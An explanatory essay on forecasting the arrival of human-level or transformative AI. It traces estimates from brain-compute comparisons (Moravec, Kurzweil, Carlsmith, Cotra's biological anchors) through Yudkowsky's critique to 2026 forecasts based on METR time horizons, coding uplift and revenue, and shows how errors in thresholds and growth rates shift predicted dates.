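Moravec recalls that he first compared switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and estimated that the brain performed about 10¹² operations per second. When he wrote this up in 1974, AI researchers had been using computers of about 1 MIPS for two decades, so the brain seemed a million times more powerful than their machines. But the cost of transistors had been falling 100-fold per decade, or by half every 18 months. He thought a project on the scale of the Apollo programme might be able to connect a million of Intel's new single-chip computers.

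In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ instructions per second. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that level before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Ten years later, he had raised his estimate to 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second, but expected cheap machines to match it in the 2020s. The higher estimate alone would have made the date later, but he also assumed that the price of computing would fall faster.

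Measured in literal MIPS, computers are far behind this forecast. A desktop processor with 16 cores, each completing four instructions per clock tick at 5 billion ticks per second, runs at 320,000 MIPS. That is about 1/300 of Moravec's figure, and less than the 2.3 million MIPS per $1,000 that his trend line gives for 2015.

The forecast looks good in FLOPS. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, used a conversion by Sandberg and Bostrom in which 2.3 million MIPS equal about a million megaflops. At that rate, 100 million MIPS are 4.3 × 10¹³ FLOPS. NVIDIA's RTX 5080, a graphics card that went on sale in January 2025 for $999, has a 32-bit peak of 5.6 × 10¹³ FLOPS. FLOPS seem the fairer test because Moravec's figure came from image-processing programs, and graphics cards are good at image processing.

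The card still falls well short on memory. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, rates brains and machines by the speed and memory of the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic them. He estimated the brain's memory at about 100 million megabytes, or one byte per synapse. The card has 16,000 megabytes, less than 1/6,000 of that.

The date also depends on whether the hardware must be affordable to buy or only to use by the hour. Grace found that a gigaflop (10⁹ FLOPS) cost about $3 in 2015, close to the $1 that Moravec's trend implied. Yet she estimated that human-level hardware already cost only about $3.30 an hour, and had fallen below $100 an hour in about 2009, while Moravec's graph doesn't reach the brain's level until around 2020. These dates are compatible because buying a machine costs far more than using it for an hour. At $3 per gigaflop, Moravec's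 4.3 × 10¹³ FLOPS cost about $130,000 to buy, or about $5 per hour over three years.

### Kurzweil's dates

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil started from $2,000 worth of neural-network chips that performed 2 billion connection calculations per second in 1997. He expected this to double every 12 months, which gives 23 doublings by 2020:

2 × 10⁹ × 2²³ ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second

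This is close to his figure of 2 × 10¹⁶ for the brain. He expected an ordinary $1,000 personal computer to reach that figure in 2025. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he assumed that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce the brain's functions and that a more detailed simulation would need 10¹⁹. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020.

The 2020 forecasts in both books require 10¹³ calculations per second per dollar. If a calculation is one floating-point operation, the RTX 5080 provides 5.6 × 10¹⁰ per dollar at 32 bits, which is 1/180 of the required figure. At 4 bits it provides about 9 × 10¹¹, or 1/11 of that figure. Inflation accounts for at most a factor of about two in these shortfalls.

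The main error was in the doubling time. By the card's 32-bit rating, computing per dollar rose about 56,000-fold between 1997 and 2025. That is 16 doublings in 28 years, or one every 21 months. If Kurzweil had assumed a doubling time of two years, his 23 doublings would have taken until 2043.

### How far an error moves the date

If the brain's true figure is k times the one a forecaster used, the crossing comes later by:

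delay = log₂(k) × doubling time

If the true figure is k times lower, the crossing comes log2(k) doubling times earlier. A 100-fold error is 6.6 doublings, so with a doubling time of two years it moves the date by about 13 years.

The same error shifts the forecast date much less if computing power grows faster. The computing power used in the largest AI training runs has recently grown about four- to fivefold per year. At fivefold, it doubles in just over five months, and a 100-fold error moves the date by about three years. The table gives the shift for some of the choices forecasters must make.

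| Choice | Factor | Shift with two-year doubling | Shift with fivefold growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate of 0.1 or 1 spikes per second | 10 | 7 years | 1.4 years |
| 1 or 100 floating-point operations per synapse operation | 100 | 13 years | 2.9 years |
| Rubin's 64-bit or 8-bit rating | 530 | 18 years | 3.9 years |
| Scaling the retina by neurons or by synapses, extreme values | 1,000 | 20 years | 4.3 years |
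| 10¹⁵ FLOPS or a seven-layer network for every neuron | 2 million | 42 years | 9 years |

When errors in the estimates multiply, the shifts they cause in the forecast date add up. If the synapse count and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of 10, and the conversion to FLOPS by a factor of 100, the date is uncertain by 27 years at the slower rate.

Fivefold annual growth can't last long, because most of it comes from spending. If computing per dollar doubles every two years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year, spending has to grow 3.5-fold a year. A $1 billion training run would then be followed five years later by one that costs about $550 billion. Once spending stops growing, the same error in the estimate for the brain again moves the date by decades.

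Carlsmith thinks there is a less than 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10²¹ FLOPS. That is a million times the 10¹⁵ he considers probably enough, a difference that moves a forecast by 40 years at the slower rate and just under nine at the faster one. His median of about 10¹⁵ applies to one type of brain model, and he warns that the experts he talked to may have been more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole. He also thinks the arguments for lower figures are stronger than those for higher ones, so any bias in his sample matters.

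### The crossing date in each unit

The next table uses the largest machines instead of $1,000 ones, because their ratings are available in more units. This makes the crossing much earlier, since a budget of $1 billion is a million times larger than $1,000, although it doesn't buy a million times as much computing power. Carlsmith lists a V100 at about $10,000 for 10¹⁴ FLOPS and Fugaku at about $1 billion for 4 × 10¹⁷, so Fugaku provides 1/25 as many FLOPS per dollar. Part of that difference comes from precision, since Fugaku's rating is for 64-bit arithmetic.

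For FLOPS, the date is when a machine first reached the figure on the TOP500 list.

| Unit | Brain's figure, per second | Machine's figure, per second | Date of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIPS, converted to FLOPS | 4.3 × 10¹³ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ (LineShine) | 2004 |
| FLOPS, from synapses and neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ (LineShine) | 2002 to 2018 |
| FLOPS, seven-layer network per neuron | 2 × 10²¹ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ (LineShine) | Not yet |
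| Synapse operations | 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ (Hala Point) | Low figure by 2024, high figure not yet |
| TEPS | 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ (H100 machine) | Low figure in 2014, high figure not by November 2025 |
| Signal distance, in millimetres | 1.9 × 10¹¹ to 1.7 × 10¹³ | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ (one 1,000-watt chip) | Before 2022 |
| Bit erasures | 10¹¹ to 6.7 × 10²¹ | 5.5 × 10²³ (Summit's 27,648 V100s, at most) | By 2018 |

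Most of these dates have passed. The supercomputer Roadrunner reached 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008, and nobody knew how to make it do what a person does. This counts against predicting AI from the date when the largest machine crosses the threshold. It counts less against Moravec, who was interested in machines cheap enough for ordinary researchers to use.

Machines have reached all but one of the FLOPS figures. The forecast date for that one depends heavily on how fast machines are assumed to improve and how precise their arithmetic must be. LineShine, which led the TOP500 ranking in June 2026, would need to be about 900 times as fast, or just under ten doublings. The ranking's top speed took about four years to double to LineShine's level, but it doubled every 17 months between 2008 and 2022. Machines would reach the figure around 2065 at the recent rate, or around 2040 at the earlier one. If 8-bit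 arithmetic is precise enough, about 114,000 Rubin processors would have the necessary peak speed today.

The largest machines passed 10¹⁵ FLOPS, one figure for the brain, in 2008, but a forecaster who wants the machine to run on the brain's 20 watts gets a much later date. The most energy-efficient supercomputer on TOP500's June list, KAIROS in Toulouse, delivers 73 gigaflops per watt. At that efficiency, 10¹⁵ FLOPS takes nearly 14 kilowatts, so efficiency would have to double more than nine times to bring the power down to 20 watts.

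### From running a brain to training one

A computer fast enough to run a human-level AI system may be far too slow to train one. Carlsmith mentions, for example, that DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go while it learned. A forecast based on training accounts for part of the difficulty of producing the software, because training turns computation and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to write.

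Ajeya Cotra built her 2020 forecast for Open Philanthropy on this idea. She used biology to estimate the total number of floating-point operations needed to train a "transformative" AI system, one that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She called each estimate a biological anchor:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Floating-point operations, roughly |
|---|---|---|
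| Lifetime | Training takes as much computation as a brain does by adulthood | 10²⁴ |
| Neural network | Training a brain-sized network follows the trends seen in smaller ones | 10³⁰ to 10³⁶ |
| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10³³ |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all our ancestors' nervous systems did | 10⁴¹ |

The lifetime anchor comes directly from Carlsmith's median. A person of 32 has lived for about a billion seconds:

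10¹⁵ FLOPS × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ floating-point operations

The neural-network anchor takes more steps, and Cotra gave it the most weight. She expected a transformative system to be somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she raised the running figure to about 10¹⁶ FLOPS. She then estimated how many examples a network of that size needs, and how long it has to run on each one before it finds out whether it did well. With round numbers for a task that gives feedback every second:

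10¹⁶ FLOPS × 1 second per example × 10¹⁵ examples = 10³¹ floating-point operations

If feedback takes 1,000 seconds, because the task is more like writing a program than predicting the next word, the total is 10³⁴.

This calculation magnifies an error in the brain's figure. Larger networks need more training examples, and Cotra assumed that the number of examples grows roughly as the 0.8 power of network size. If the brain's figure is 100 times too low, the network needs 100 times the computation per example and about 40 times as many examples, so the training estimate is 4,000 times too low. The error grows from 6.6 doublings to 12. Researchers at DeepMind suggested in 2022 that the number of examples should grow in direct proportion to network size, which would make the training estimate 10,000 times too low.

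Cotra then estimated how much training people could afford in each future year, using trends in hardware prices, spending and the efficiency of algorithms. Combining the anchors gave a median date of about 2050. In 2022, she moved her own median to about 2040. She now required only AI that could automate AI research, and had come to think that tasks with quick feedback might be enough to train it.

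Training runs have since passed the lifetime anchor. Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations in 2022, and the largest runs of 2025 took more than 10²⁶. None of these runs produced a system that could do everything an adult can, so the plain lifetime figure was too low. Cotra had expected this and gave the figure little weight.

Her assumption about algorithms looks like a bigger mistake than any in the figure for the brain. She expected the computation needed for a given result to halve every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over six years, halving every eight months cuts the computation needed about 500-fold, while halving every two and a half years cuts it about fivefold. That difference, a factor of about 100, is as large as the uncertainty in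 how many floating-point operations equal one synapse operation.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* attacks the whole approach. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy in such different ways. He argues that they also use computation differently, so the brain's operations per second don't usefully constrain the date of human-level AI. The number of operations a machine needs depends on its algorithms, and people keep discovering new ones.

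He also cited Moravec's record as evidence against the method. A forecaster in 1988 could have followed the same steps and confidently expected human-level AI by around 2010.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's method was more useful as a loose upper limit on how long transformative AI might take. If brute-force training of a brain-sized network would work at some price, transformative AI should arrive by the time people can pay that price, and a better method could only bring it sooner. The blogger Scott Alexander thought the comparison was somewhat informative if natural and artificial devices are usually within a few orders of magnitude of each other in efficiency.

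The strength of Yudkowsky's objection depends on how fast computing grows. Suppose the number of machine operations equivalent to one brain operation is uncertain by a factor of a million in either direction. If computing doubles every two years, the forecast date could be off by 40 years either way, which makes the brain's figure useless. If computing grows fivefold per year, the date could be off by about nine years either way, which is still informative to someone who would otherwise have said "this century". This uncertainty weakens Karnofsky's more modest claim less than it weakens a median date, but his claim depends on brute-force training working at all, which can't be established from the brain's figure.

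### Forecasting from measured results

Forecasters can avoid the exchange rate by measuring what AI systems achieve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests models on tasks that it has also timed people doing. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. A model that completes half of the tasks that take people two hours has a two-hour horizon, regardless of its hardware or how many operations it uses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons doubled every four months on the original plot.

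The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used these horizons to predict when AI companies will have an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more anchors, coding uplift (the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies) and the leading AI company's revenue.

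These anchors don't need a figure for the brain, but each still needs a threshold, a trend and a crossing date. The same rule for errors therefore applies, with the threshold now the uncertain number. Suppose a model's horizon is 16 hours and doubles every four months. It would reach a working month of 167 hours in a bit over a year, and a working year of 2,000 hours in a little over two years. The AI Futures Project says it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. Its forecasters also disagree with others about how much the doubling time will shrink, which can change the predicted date a great deal.

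### When the test runs out of hard tasks

A test can only measure a horizon within the range of its tasks, whereas a peak rating in FLOPS has no such limit. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Once a model succeeds at almost every task, its horizon could be just past the longest one or many times longer.

The full title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

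The choice of tasks can also change a horizon greatly. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons on software tasks with easily checked results are about 20 times as long as on METR's suite. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, they are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. Horizons on the first kind of task are therefore roughly 40 to 60 times as long as on the second, a difference that moves a forecast date by about two years if horizons double every four months.

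The technology writer Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks the error is larger and growing. He argues that tests favour tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, while real work is messier. In OpenAI's internal data, the length of task that its models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. His evidence includes little data from Anthropic, the company where AI may be speeding up research the most, because Anthropic hadn't released as much detail.

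### Uplift and revenue

Coding uplift is the AI Futures Project's preferred anchor, because its forecasters find it easier to say what level an Automated Coder would reach. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. (An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no speedup, so the speedup itself is the part above 1.) Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

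log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives a date of May 2028. If today's uplift were 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower limit, the date would move to about spring 2030. This two-year delay is small compared with the decades by which a brain estimate can shift a forecast. It is small because the doubling time is so short, but the doubling time is itself poorly measured.

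Surveys of Anthropic employees put uplift at 1.25 in late 2025 and 4 about seven months later, which would mean a doubling time of two months. But the earlier number is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool, and the later one is a geometric mean. Programmers may also overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

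Revenue is much easier to count. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in a year, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. A forecaster still has to guess how high revenue will be when an Automated Coder arrives. If revenue grows sixfold per year, a guess ten times too low puts the forecast date 15 months too early. If growth slows to OpenAI's threefold, the same guess puts it about two years too early. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers instead of training new models, so it can rise without any improvement in AI.

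In August, the three anchors gave similar dates. This agreement deserves little weight, although Kokotajlo took it as a reason for slightly more confidence. The same few people chose the inputs for all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views, despite trying not to look at the results while choosing.

### What happened to the August forecast

The August forecast held up for less than three months. In November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That implies that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. In the AI Futures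 Project's most aggressive model, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group's simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of this happening in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

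A forecast based on operation counts would have missed this acceleration. METR was confident that it didn't come from faster growth in training computation. The AI Futures Project had written in August that treating training computation as the single number that determines capability seemed "increasingly fraught".

The evidence for the speedup is much harder to check than a supercomputer's peak FLOPS, which anyone can recalculate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders have to take much of METR's estimate on trust.
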